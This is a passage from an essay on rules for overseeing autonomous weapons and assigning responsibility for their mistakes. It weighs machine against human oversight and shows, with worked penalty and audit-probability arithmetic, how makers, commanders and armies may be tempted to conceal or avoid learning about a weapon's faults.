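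Wood and Rebera think it may sometimes be appropriate to let one machine oversee another, since a machine doesn't get tired or distracted. But they argue that people notice things nobody thought to list. Their example is an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He may be a lawful target, but a human soldier might still decide not to shoot. A machine overseer would classify the attack as correct and let it go ahead.

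In these four cases, a rule for the armed forces as a whole works best, provided that it also binds the maker and one official is responsible for the chain. It stops the weapon with the bus fault and lets the experienced crew keep flying. The layered rule is safer where an army has the resources for it, and its list of duties would help the official see what is missing.

### What each rule rewards

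A rule also changes what people choose to find out. Lindelauf and Meerveld describe companies that keep their methods opaque for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and a company with a known fault has more to lose. Suppose disclosing the bus fault carries a 30% chance of losing a contract worth $20 million in profit. Disclosure would cost the company $6 million on average. If investigators had a 10% chance of discovering the concealed result, a company that cared only about money would conceal it unless the penalty exceeded $60 million. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty above $10 million would be enough to make the company disclose it.

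A company can escape a duty to disclose known faults by not looking for them. If it never tests its weapon near buses, it won't know of any faults there to disclose. The purchase contract therefore has to specify which tests the company must run, and the army's own testers should add others that the company can't see in advance. A certification rule that treats the maker's knowledge as sufficient makes the problem worse, because the maker then gains nothing by sharing what it knows.

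Users also have reasons not to ask about a weapon's likely mistakes. If investigators judge a commander only by what the commander knew, every question creates a risk, because the answer might rule out a useful attack or later serve as evidence. Under Wood and Rebera's default, people who don't know a weapon's likely mistakes may not deploy it, so a commander who wants to use it has to ask. A certificate can discourage asking by suggesting that somebody else has already done the thinking. NDU Press (2020) lists among the objections to autonomous weapons that they could encourage misguided trust in the machine and let people abdicate responsibility. Wood fears that explainability could become a "check box" in the same way, so that armies field explainable weapons that nobody in the unit can predict.

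Danks is more optimistic about the incentives on users. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, he says that Western militaries hold the person who deployed a weapon responsible for its failures, which gives that person a strong reason not to use weapons they don't trust. This incentive works if militaries do assign the blame, and if the person can tell a trustworthy weapon from one with a hidden fault. The practice might also put blame on an operator who had no way of finding out about the buses.

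Under an institutional rule, offices have an incentive to protect themselves by forwarding everything. A commander who receives 900 pages has been sent the warning about buses but may miss it. The official responsible for the chain should therefore check what commanders can forecast after reading the material, for instance by asking a few of them how the weapon will behave near a bus station. Under a results rule, an army has an incentive not to count victims, because harm from strikes it never investigates won't appear in its record.

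Besides penalties, makers could be encouraged to disclose faults if the army promised to keep buying the weapon under a restriction such as "not near parked buses". Disclosure might then cost the company $1 million instead of $6 million. Even if a hidden fault had only a 10% chance of discovery, a penalty above $10 million would make disclosing it cheaper than hiding it.
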